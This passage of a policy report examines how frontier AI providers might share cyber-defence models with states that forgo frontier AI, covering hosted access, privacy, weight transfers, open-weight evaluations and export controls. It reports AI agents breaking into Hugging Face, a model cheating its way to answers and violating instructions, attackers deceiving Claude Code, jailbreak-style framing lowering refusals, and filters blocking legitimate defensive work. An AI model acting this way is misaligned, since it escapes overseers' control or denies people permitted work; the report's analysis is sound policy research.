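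NATO's use has been much larger. Its communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's models, and they have used up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word) in a month. AI agents reread much of the same material as they work, so the total is a poor guide to how much code NATO has examined. But heavy use can be expensive. Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens for its Mythos Preview model once free credits ran out. At that rate, 300 billion input tokens a month would cost $7.5 million, and output tokens cost more. NATO may well pay OpenAI less.

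Public reports name eight individual states with access for a government body or for organisations within the country, along with NATO and the EU.

| Recipient | Reported access | Formal US ally? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | OpenAI models for core institutions; Mythos Preview | Alliance body |
| European Union | OpenAI models and Mythos Preview for ENISA | 23 of 27 members belong to NATO |
| Britain | Mythos Preview for the AI Security Institute | Yes |
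| France | OpenAI models for the cyber agency ANSSI; Mythos Preview for some organisations | Yes |
| Germany | OpenAI models for a national agency | Yes |
| Poland | OpenAI models for a national agency | Yes |
| Canada | Mythos Preview for some organisations | Yes |
| Australia | Mythos Preview for the government and some companies | Yes |
| Ukraine | OpenAI models for the digital ministry | No |
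| India | Mythos Preview for some organisations | No |

Of the countries listed, only Ukraine and India are not formal US allies, and both cooperate with Washington on defence. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic counted more than 15 countries in its June expansion alone. Still, it mostly shows that American companies will vet agencies the US government already trusts. Many of the states whose restraint would matter most do not have that trust.

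OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for poorer recipients, again starting with the United States. In September the company said it intended to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks.

A deal in which states forgo frontier AI would have to replace this discretion with something closer to a right of access. OpenAI says that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access, and a US government promise of access would not by itself bind the company. The government would need a law or contract that obliged OpenAI to serve any agency that met published conditions and to give reasons for any refusal. Even then, the government itself could end a state's access. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

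### What the provider learns

A ministry that uses a hosted scanner reveals its unfixed flaws to the provider, as does a state that submits its code for analysis. The ministry's use of the scanner can also show the provider which systems it runs, which ones worry its engineers, and how long repairs take. A sudden burst of questions about one piece of malicious software would suggest that someone had broken into the ministry's systems.

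How much user data the provider keeps depends on its terms, which can change. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep users' sessions on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate misuse. Some businesses with sensitive data objected, according to *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026).

In the autumn, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their session data to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. After they protested, Johnson reports, the company's safety lead said that users could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. A government would want such terms in an agreement that the company could not change just by sending a notice.

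One common answer is regional hosting, in which the machines stand in or near the recipient's territory and local staff run them. This limits what the provider's employees can see. It gives less protection against the provider's government, because the American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities, with a suitable legal order, demand data that American companies control wherever they store it. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a senior legal executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. A locally owned operator might offer better protection, but the provider would have to trust it with custody of the weights.

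Another answer is to detect misuse without having staff read the content. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, announced in August 2026, automatically looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's sessions. It sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, without showing its staff the requests or answers. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) explains that the records stay either on the customer's own infrastructure or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI now requires this system for any project that uses GPT-6 Cyber without letting OpenAI retain data.

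The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that the design was feasible but would be hard to verify. He said Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI keeps the alert and leaves the investigation to the customer. OpenAI's approach suits a bank, which wants to catch a rogue employee as much as OpenAI does. It suits a government under suspicion much less well, because that government would hold the evidence. The provider could still cut off the government's access based on the alert, but an innocent ministry might then have to clear its name by handing over the records it wanted to protect.

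Encrypted processing would keep the operator from reading the code even while the model works on it. Some processors can encrypt a program's memory and sign a statement of which software they are running. The ministry's computer checks that statement before it sends anything. The filters would have to run inside the same protected memory. The recipient's experts would also need to inspect the software beforehand, because the signature proves only which program is running.

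The protection weakens when an attacker can physically reach the machine. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from several kinds of protected processor. Whichever side houses the machines could use such an attack against the other, and a recipient that did so could put the provider's model weights at risk. A jointly guarded site would help both sides, although using guards from two governments would add considerable cost and delay.

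### Screening DNA without reading the order

The screening of DNA orders, in biosecurity, is a better example of a service that works without seeing its customers' secrets. Customers do not want outsiders to read their designs, and screeners do not want to publish a list of dangerous sequences that someone could use as a guide.

SecureDNA, a free service run by a Swiss foundation, protects both. Baum, Berlips, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. In simplified form, it works like this:

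1. The DNA company's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long. It also translates the DNA into the protein sequences it could encode and cuts those up too.
2. The computer turns each piece, *x*, into a point on an elliptic curve, *H*(*x*). It multiplies the point by a random secret number, *r*, and sends the result, *rH*(*x*), to a group of key servers. Because *r* is random, the servers cannot tell what *x* was.
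3. Each key server holds a share of another secret number, *k*. It applies its share and sends back the result. The company's computer combines the replies to get *krH*(*x*).
4. The computer removes its own *r*, which leaves *kH*(*x*). It has scrambled the piece with *k* without ever learning *k*.
5. The computer sends *kH*(*x*) to a database that holds *kH*(*h*) for every listed hazard, *h*. Equal pieces give equal values, so a match reveals a hazard.

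The database operator sees only scrambled values, and the DNA company learns only whether pieces of its own order match. A dishonest customer could try to work out what is on the list by submitting many guesses, but each guess must pass through the key servers, which can limit how many are allowed. Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made.

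Scrambling prevents the service from looking for sequences that merely resemble a hazard, because changing one letter produces a completely different value. The service's builders add hazard variants that they predict would still work, but a toxin that AI has redesigned thoroughly enough may match none of them. The design also depends on an elliptic curve of about the size that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects is weak after the December 2026 encryption warning. If he is right, someone with a known hazard and its scrambled form might recover *k* and test guesses about what customers had ordered. Step 2 would still reveal nothing to the key servers, because *r* hides each piece regardless of the curve's strength.

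This method works for simple questions, such as whether two pieces are equal. Finding a flaw in a billing system requires tracing how thousands of lines of code interact, and no major provider runs a frontier model on code that stays encrypted throughout. A state that forgoes frontier AI could therefore have its DNA orders screened privately, but it would have to trust the provider more if it wanted its software examined.

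A health ministry might also want a hosted model to analyse an outbreak or propose vaccine candidates, but trusted access is less developed in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which gives vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted model that still refuses to help with weapons. Anthropic's cyber tiers leave its biology safeguards in place for everyone, so a ministry could qualify to test power grids and still find its virologists' questions blocked. Caution is understandable, because withdrawing access does not take back an answer about how to make a virus spread more easily, and no patch can remove the danger afterwards.

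### When the customer is a state

Vetting a company relies heavily on its government, which issues the registration number and passports and whose courts can punish a company that lies. When the customer is the government itself, those checks come from the party being vetted. Anthropic asks a government team applying for Red Team Access to name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that its tests are approved. The team must also provide certifications, published work or a redacted test report. This information can show that the team is real and competent, but not who else in the government will read its findings.

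A company can authorise security tests only on systems it controls, but a government can pass a law that gives its agency authority over every network in the country. The agency could then "authorise" a test of an opposition newspaper's server. A provider would need its own rule for these cases, such as requiring consent from whoever runs the system.

How a government organises its agencies gives some indication of the risk. France's ANSSI handles defence and is separate from the foreign intelligence service. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also spies abroad, and the American NSA handles both defence and foreign intelligence. A provider could insist on dealing with a civilian agency, but nothing would stop that agency from passing on what it found. Even allies do not strictly separate defence from offence. Participants in NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, which trains people for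 offensive operations, built and tested AI agents in Daybreak, a programme OpenAI describes as for authorised defensive work.

Monitoring catches some attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The operators had told the model that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were doing defensive tests. Proper vetting would have exposed that claim as false, but it would have been less useful against misuse by a real government agency with a defensive role.

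Logs are most useful for detecting misuse when someone uses a service to attack a live target that the account has no permission to touch. They are less useful when an agency finds a flaw in software that both its own hospitals and a neighbour's use. The agency has good reason to look for it, and its session will look entirely defensive. The misuse comes later, if the agency keeps the flaw secret and passes it to the country's spies. Whether any service can teach defence without also helping attackers is a wider question, but a provider can at least make this kind of hoarding harder.

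An agreement could require the recipient to report every serious flaw in shared software to its maker within, say, thirty days. The provider could check those reports against its own record of the model's findings. Its knowledge of the recipient's queries would then help protect everyone else who runs the same software. However, the provider would have to keep findings that privacy systems are designed to hide from it. As a compromise, it could keep full records only for software used in several countries, and let the recipient hold the keys to everything concerning the recipient's own systems.

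The recipient should also be able to audit the provider. The recipient's inspectors could check which of the provider's employees had opened the recipient's records, whether any government had demanded them, and whether the provider had reported flaws to its own country's intelligence services before telling the recipient. American law can forbid a company from revealing some government demands, so an audit clause would need the US government's agreement as well as the company's. The US government has its own reasons to want to know about flaws in foreign networks, so it may be less willing to agree to audits than to the access itself.

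## The case for handing over the models

If a ministry ran a model on its own machines, no one abroad could switch the model off. The ministry would also not need to audit the provider, because the provider would see none of its work.

The ministry's engineers could also train the model further on the tax office's 2004 program, including its local-language comments, and on records of past break-ins that few governments would send abroad. They could let it search live systems all night without paying a foreign company by the token.

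Running a model costs far less than building one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) finds that most states can afford to control how models run on their territory but could not train a frontier model. It estimates that the infrastructure for running capable models in government and critical services costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an existing model to a national language or field costs single-digit millions, and the staff to test and operate such systems cost tens of millions a year. Training programmes for the 2026 generation of frontier models cost hundreds of millions each, and projections for late 2027 range from one to three billion dollars. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a restraining state could afford to run models, which its promise would still allow.

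Woodward and Rogoyski advise all states that depend on foreign AI, whether or not they have promised restraint, to store a model's weights at home, buy enough chips to run it, and regularly practise switching to it. Losing a foreign service would then weaken a country's defences without removing them. They don't expect the stored model to match an attacker's best one, but much defensive work, such as sorting log entries, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, does not need the best model.

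Much of the AI industry supports open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement dated 24 July, argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic had not signed when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories were trying to persuade American officials not to restrict open models, and many sell the chips or cloud computing that such models need. Their point about single points of failure applies especially to a country whose only AI defence is an account with one foreign company.

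### Four ways to hand over a model

The recipient's freedom depends on the form of the transfer.

| Form | Who can copy it | Who can alter it | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Anyone | The developer may publish new versions, and users can make their own |
| Licensed weights on national servers | The recipient, though the licence forbids passing copies on | The recipient, within terms the provider can hardly enforce | The provider supplies new versions and the recipient decides when to install them |
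| Sealed hardware | Only the provider, unless someone breaks the seal | The provider, although the recipient can supply instructions and documents | The provider, with the recipient's cooperation if the machine is offline |
| Small specialised model | Usually the recipient | The recipient, with modest equipment | The recipient can retrain it, or wait for the provider |

Open release is the simplest way to hand over a model. It needs no negotiation, and a state that forgoes frontier AI could download an open model today. But it is also the hardest form to use as a bargaining chip, because states that made no promise can download the model too.

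Licensing the weights would let a provider share a stronger model than it would publish. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, so companies can do this when they trust the customer. A foreign ministry would be much harder to trust. The licence might forbid the ministry to copy the weights, remove safeguards or use the model against other countries, but the provider could not monitor the servers and would probably learn of a breach only if someone leaked it.

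Sealed hardware is meant to let the recipient run the model without gaining access to its weights. The provider delivers the weights encrypted, on a machine with a protected processor of the kind that can also keep hosted work private. A key server releases the decryption key only if the processor reports that it is running the approved software. The ministry can keep its code in its own building while the provider's filters stay in place. Since 2025 Google has sold its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection, on Nvidia chips that can protect the model in this way.

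The ministry's independence then depends on who runs the key server. If the machine needs a new key from the provider each time it restarts, the provider can stop the model by withholding the key, and the ministry has little more independence than it had with a hosted service. A permanent key inside the machine avoids this, but the ministry would still need the provider's help when chips failed. The seal is also weaker than it sounds, because the ministry has the physical access to the machine that the TEE.fail attack requires.

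Small specialised models handle a narrow range of tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for the Māori language and a program that lets East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A model that only sorts hospital network alerts could similarly run on a single server. It would be of little use to an attacker, and local engineers could retrain it when the network changed. A model that looks for outbreaks in clinic reports would suit a health ministry for the same reasons, and patient records would stay in the country. However, some small defensive models are also useful to attackers, such as one that is good at finding flaws in software.

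### What it takes to run one

The largest open-weight models need much more than a single server. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces computation, but the chips must hold the whole model in memory because the next token may need different ones. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison.

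Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends linked groups of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, but the model can run on fewer. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, sets the minimum at eight Nvidia GB300 chips, with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, and advises using several machines for production traffic. In July, the cloud company Hyperstack got the model running on 32 older H100 chips, which together rent for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year for one copy running continuously.

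But a provider can cut off a rented machine as easily as a rented model, so a ministry that wanted independence would have to buy the chips. It would also need spare parts, reliable power and engineers to keep the system running, which helps explain why Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates start in the tens of millions. Several small states could share one installation, although the host could then cut off the others. Moonshot's licence should not be a problem for a ministry using K3 for its own work. But businesses that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million in a year need a separate agreement, and this requirement might apply to a large state-owned cloud company.

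Chips that run a model can also train one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Training K3 further on ten billion tokens of local code and documents would therefore take about 6 × 10^21 operations, which is below the 10^22 at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval. However, 64 GB300s working at typical efficiency could reach 10^24 operations, the level at which the treaty would ban training, in roughly half a year. A restraining state that bought the recommended equipment would have to let inspectors check how it was used.

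### How good the freely available models are

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 shortly before its weights came out. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, the day before the industry statement.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

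| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench. Before K3, the best open-weight model for cyber work was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. K3 attempted all of this work despite its safeguards.

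UK AISI and CAISI caution that their results are preliminary and that the way K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests. Their broader rating of K3's cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the ratings of other models. They also note that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had built in a route for the attacker, and K3 started with a foothold inside. The single success shows that K3 can take over a small, badly defended network once it has been given access, but it is much weaker evidence that K3 could take over a well-run bank's network.

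The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and most customers never get those versions. OpenAI's general model, for example, completed hardly any advanced requests from defenders with Blue access. A ministry with that level of access might get more help simulating an attack from a downloaded K3 than from a much stronger model that refused. This comparison is loose because it draws on different tests. Neither of the joint tests measured how well K3 finds and repairs flaws in a billing system, which is what the ministry would mostly want it for.

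The security company Irregular reached similar conclusions. K3 solved challenges in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved none, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified K3 solutions on a harder set.

Stronger open-weight models have appeared since. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 now leads them on a cyber index kept by the research group Epoch AI, matching the level the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier. The lag is shorter for general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found on 3 December that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. It counted only models the public could use, so the companies' unreleased models are further ahead.

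These lags limit both what a provider can offer in exchange for restraint and what it risks. Handing over a closed model no better than GLM-5.3 would give attackers little they cannot already download, but would also give the recipient little beyond support and training. A private transfer is valuable to the recipient only if the model is better than the open ones, which is also when a leak would do the most harm.

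### Why a provider might refuse

Nobody can take back weights once they are shared, and even the signatories of Microsoft's statement concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Weights transferred privately can still leak, since a file the size of K3's fits on one portable hard drive. If a provider gave the same model to thirty governments, the model would be only as safe as the government with the weakest security could keep it.

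Safeguards also become much less effective, because people who hold a model's weights can train out its refusals, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. K3 had few refusals to remove, judging by what it attempted in the joint evaluation.

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material used to develop K3.1 Pro but kept the model's general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Some developers similarly filter biological data out of training. It is harder to teach a model a skill it never learned than to remove its refusal to use one it already has.

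In this case, though, the removal may have been superficial. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with more training on top, so it may retain much of K3's knowledge. K3 itself also remains available to anyone. The removal also makes the model less useful to defenders, because a ministry needs some of the removed skills to test its own hospitals' networks. If a provider makes its model safe enough to give away, the recipient might no longer want it for that testing.

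A transferred model also becomes outdated quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By December two newer OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). With their cyber safeguards switched off, they succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models on sale when K3 came out, failed every time. A ministry that had received GPT-5.6 Sol in July and nothing since would now be defending its networks with a model much weaker than those attackers could be using.

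The provider could promise new weights every six months. That would keep the defence current, but each delivery would be another chance for the weights to leak. The recipient would also be waiting on a foreign company again, although it could keep using the old model in the meantime.

The recipient also becomes responsible for controlling its agents. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises stating explicit limits. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in tests by Irregular and violated instructions in separate Irregular tests. OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, and a ministry with a small security team is unlikely to do better by default.

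Woodward and Rogoyski are more hopeful on this point, since an organisation can learn containment without building a frontier model. It can give each agent only the passwords its task requires, restrict which networks the agent can reach, and watch for unusual activity. These are familiar security practices that a ministry needs anyway. But many of the states that would gain most from outside help have too few staff to carry them out. For those states, a small model with one narrow task is probably a better first transfer than a general agent that can move freely through a hospital network.

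### When weights became an export

A provider also needs its government's permission, or at least its tolerance. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended US export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the rule created a new category, 4E091, for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

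The framework also sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and everyone else had a cap on the computing power they could import. Several allies objected to being in the capped group. A bargain over restraint would have fitted awkwardly into this system, because a country's group depended mainly on its relationship with Washington, not on any promise about its own AI.

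The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The underlying export laws remained, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. A company that agreed to deliver weights to a restraining state would have less guidance than under the 2025 rule, with no threshold or list of eligible countries to check, and the department could stop the delivery at any point by sending a letter. The US government would have to write the permission into the agreement, with a licence that lasted as long as the state kept its promise.

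Chinese models do not remove this uncertainty. In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and to restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered model weights, Chinese companies might have to stop publishing their best cyber models, or weaken them before release, as Moonshot did. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights, along with the chips to run them. A ministry that downloaded GLM-5.3 this winter could keep using it whatever Beijing decided, though it might never get a newer version.

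## Whether cyber AI can defend without helping attackers

If an AI could protect a hospital's network but was useless for attacking one, the choice between sharing patches, hosted tools and models would be easy. A provider could give the model to any state without vetting or monitoring, and the state could run it independently. Supporters of output sharing doubt that such a model can exist. Supporters of hosted services think a provider can keep the dangerous skills out of reach by controlling the machines the model runs on. Supporters of transferring models reply that attackers can already download models with much of the same skill. Who is right depends partly on the defensive task.

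### From sorting logs to writing patches

A hospital's computers record every login, file transfer and error. Log triage means picking out the few records that deserve an engineer's attention. A model that does only this is almost useless to an outsider, but it can help an intruder who has already copied the hospital's data, because similar sorting can find an administrator's account or the most valuable files. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect attackers to use AI in this way.

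Intrusion detection looks for an attack in progress. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can rehearse against it and adjust the traffic until it goes undetected. If the detector is hosted, its operator can limit the number of attempts. But even a stolen copy only helps attackers hide an attack they already have. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defence has more to gain from automation than offence, which depends on creative deception. Murphy and Stone also expect defenders to win this contest eventually, because they control the network and can watch all of it.

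Code review lets programmers find and fix flaws in new code before anyone installs it. If the code is public, attackers can also review each change for flaws the maintainers missed. Review should favour defenders in the long run, but hospitals mostly run existing software, and reviewing new code does not remove the flaws already there.

Attackers and defenders both want a list of the flaws in installed software. The cyber chapter of the Mythos Preview system card, *Section 3*, classes vulnerability detection as "dual use" and exploit development as "high risk dual use". Confirming a flaw falls between the two. Scanners raise false alarms, so engineers want a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, a proof of concept need only crash the program, while a published exploit gives an attacker a command line on the server.

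Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, measured how far apart the two are. Three security experts rated what a minimal proof of concept would give an attacker for each of 430 flaws:

1. It shows that the flaw is reachable, but gives no real control.
2. It gives limited control, such as overwriting a small area of memory.
3. It gives a general tool for attack, such as the ability to write anywhere in memory.
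4. It achieves the break-in, or would after trivial changes.

The researchers then asked two open-weight models to build full exploits, with and without a working proof of concept. At level 3, the proof of concept raised MiMo V2.6 Pro's successes from 11 to 18 out of 24, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 14 to 17. At level 4, it raised them from 21 and 15, respectively, to 26 out of 27 for both models. The researchers therefore drew the line between levels 2 and 3. This line is hard to apply because any two experts place the same flaw on the same side only 82% of the time.

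Writing a patch for a known flaw gives an attacker little beyond what the finished patch reveals. Checking the patch is more dangerous because it requires attacking the repaired program to see whether the patch works.

### Why the skills may be inseparable

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not train it specifically for this, and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a developer could not remove the skill without also making the model worse at fixing flaws. A model that understands a program well enough to fix a memory error probably also understands how to exploit that error.

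Triggering a flaw is nevertheless different from exploiting it, and for a while models could do the first but were poor at the second. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws could trigger them, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress towards taking control. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 patched flaws, Opus 4.6 built working exploits for 15 and its successor Mythos Preview for 157, with two hours for each attempt. Nobody designed the earlier gap as a safety measure, and it closed within months as general ability improved.

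Reliable repair also seems to need some skill at attack. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems in both roles in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* After a defending system had stopped the original exploit, a different exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks, though some checks were on unfinished repairs. A patching tool with no ability to attack would miss many such mistakes because it could not build the second exploit that reveals them. In another experiment, an attacking system that could read the defender's changes won 115 of 117 rounds. The rounds were not independent, and the attacker also won if the defender's patch broke the program, so the result exaggerates how often it got past a sound repair.

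### The AI Cyber Challenge

The opposite argument is that the recipient doesn't need every skill the tool uses. A narrow detector can raise alarms without being able to write code. A patching system can privately find and trigger a flaw, write a fix and test it by attacking the patched program, then give the recipient only the fix.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how much of this work could run without people. Its two-year AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025 with a final between seven teams, chosen from 42. According to *SoK*, a study of that final (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and each team's system then worked on its own for about 143 hours. Every team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial AI models.

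A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw, and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Faster answers earned more. Systems could also earn points for judging whether a bug report was correct and for linking their findings about the same flaw. Inaccurate submissions lowered a system's total score.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues, who had the full competition records, count 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

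DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be a single triggering input or a correct verdict on a bug report. The total bill was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched, although that money also paid for all the other findings. That is still cheap for a hospital system, but a ministry should not budget only $152 per repair.

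The final only partly supports the idea of a purely defensive tool. All seven systems built patches from inputs that triggered the flaw. Three also tried to patch without such an input, but they limited how many of these patches they submitted because the risk of error was higher. Patch accuracy ranged from 23% for one team to 100% for another. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler patching agents the triggering inputs and reviewed the results by hand. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the cause in place, and others changed what the program did. A ministry that received only finished patches would need its own engineers to catch such errors, or a provider that reliably caught them.

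### What the released systems give an attacker

DARPA arranged for all seven teams in the contest to release their systems as open-source software, four of them on the day it announced the results. The systems produce both fixes and inputs that trigger the flaws, because the contest rewarded both. Anyone looking for zero-days can therefore run only the part that finds flaws.

Several things limit what that person gains. The systems need a program's source code and a prepared way of feeding it test inputs, which the organisers supplied. They usually only prove that a flaw exists, so someone still has to build the exploit. Much of their ability to find flaws was also already available. In laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on many altered inputs, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competing systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, and most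 of that improvement came from language models.

The teams relied almost entirely on commercial models, whose providers can refuse requests and close accounts. This protected against misuse better in 2025 than it does now, because an attacker could now adapt the released software to run with a capable open-weight model. The attacker would still have to make it run reliably, which was hard even for the finalists. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the contest.

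Defenders have benefited from the same technology. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 more flaws during a follow-up programme, which ended in March 2026 and rewarded them for working with the software's maintainers. Once maintainers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, an attacker who runs the same system will not find that flaw in the updated software.

### Three barriers to misuse

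Three things can stop a defensive tool from helping attackers: the model may be unable to carry out attacks, it may refuse to, or the software around it may block the request or withhold the result. How long each barrier lasts depends on whether the state receives outputs, a hosted service or the model itself.

| Barrier | In a hosted service | After a model transfer |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Lasts until the provider installs a more capable model | Lasts until someone trains the missing skill into it |
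| What the model agrees to do | Lasts, although users can search for wording that gets round it | The recipient can train the refusals away |
| What the surrounding software lets through | Lasts while the provider runs the software | Disappears, unless sealed hardware keeps the filters in place |

Today's leading hosted services rely heavily on software around the model to block harmful requests. When Saebo and colleagues asked seven closed models to analyse, prove and exploit 430 flaws, they recorded 5,614 refusals. Providers' filters, including those that switched the user to a weaker model, produced 99.5% of them. The filters often stopped a request before the model had done any work, so these figures don't show how often the models themselves would have refused. Nobody can therefore infer from a hosted model's good behaviour how it would behave once its weights were on a ministry's server.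 The three open-weight models in the same test each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests.

Filters can also hinder defenders. Five of the seven closed models blocked every request for a proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts had placed at the two safer levels. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, leading models refused important defensive work, so the company ran open-weight models instead. Trusted access eases this problem, but only for vetted users.

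Filters also don't stop everything. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests, but only 20.8% when the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment. In twelve cases across the whole test, a filter cut off the session only after the model had saved a working proof of concept or exploit where the user could retrieve it. A provider could prevent this by keeping the workspace on its own machines and releasing results only after checking them.

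A service that returned only patches would be stricter still, but it would have to refuse other people's code, because users could work out the flaws from the patches.

Limiting the model's abilities is the only one of the three barriers that can still work after an ordinary transfer. It works best for narrow models such as alert sorters, because training an alert sorter to write exploits would be harder than downloading a general model that already can. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can remove a model's attacking skill while keeping its ability to find and repair flaws.

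### Why equal access can bring unequal benefit

A tool equally good at attack and defence could still leave a state that forgoes frontier AI worse off. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) argues that the advantage depends on the value of an operation to each side minus its cost, not on technology alone. The cost depends heavily on how well each organisation manages complicated technology. In a later summary for the academic forum ISSF, Slayton concludes that the balance exists between two particular adversaries, not across cyberspace as a whole. The same scanner could therefore favour defence when a skilled agency faces a criminal gang, and offence when that gang faces a health ministry with three engineers.

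Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that attacked Iranian nuclear enrichment facilities in 2010. A critic writing for ISSF objected that Stuxnet was probably too unusual to support a general theory, but agreed that the skill of security staff was the important variable.

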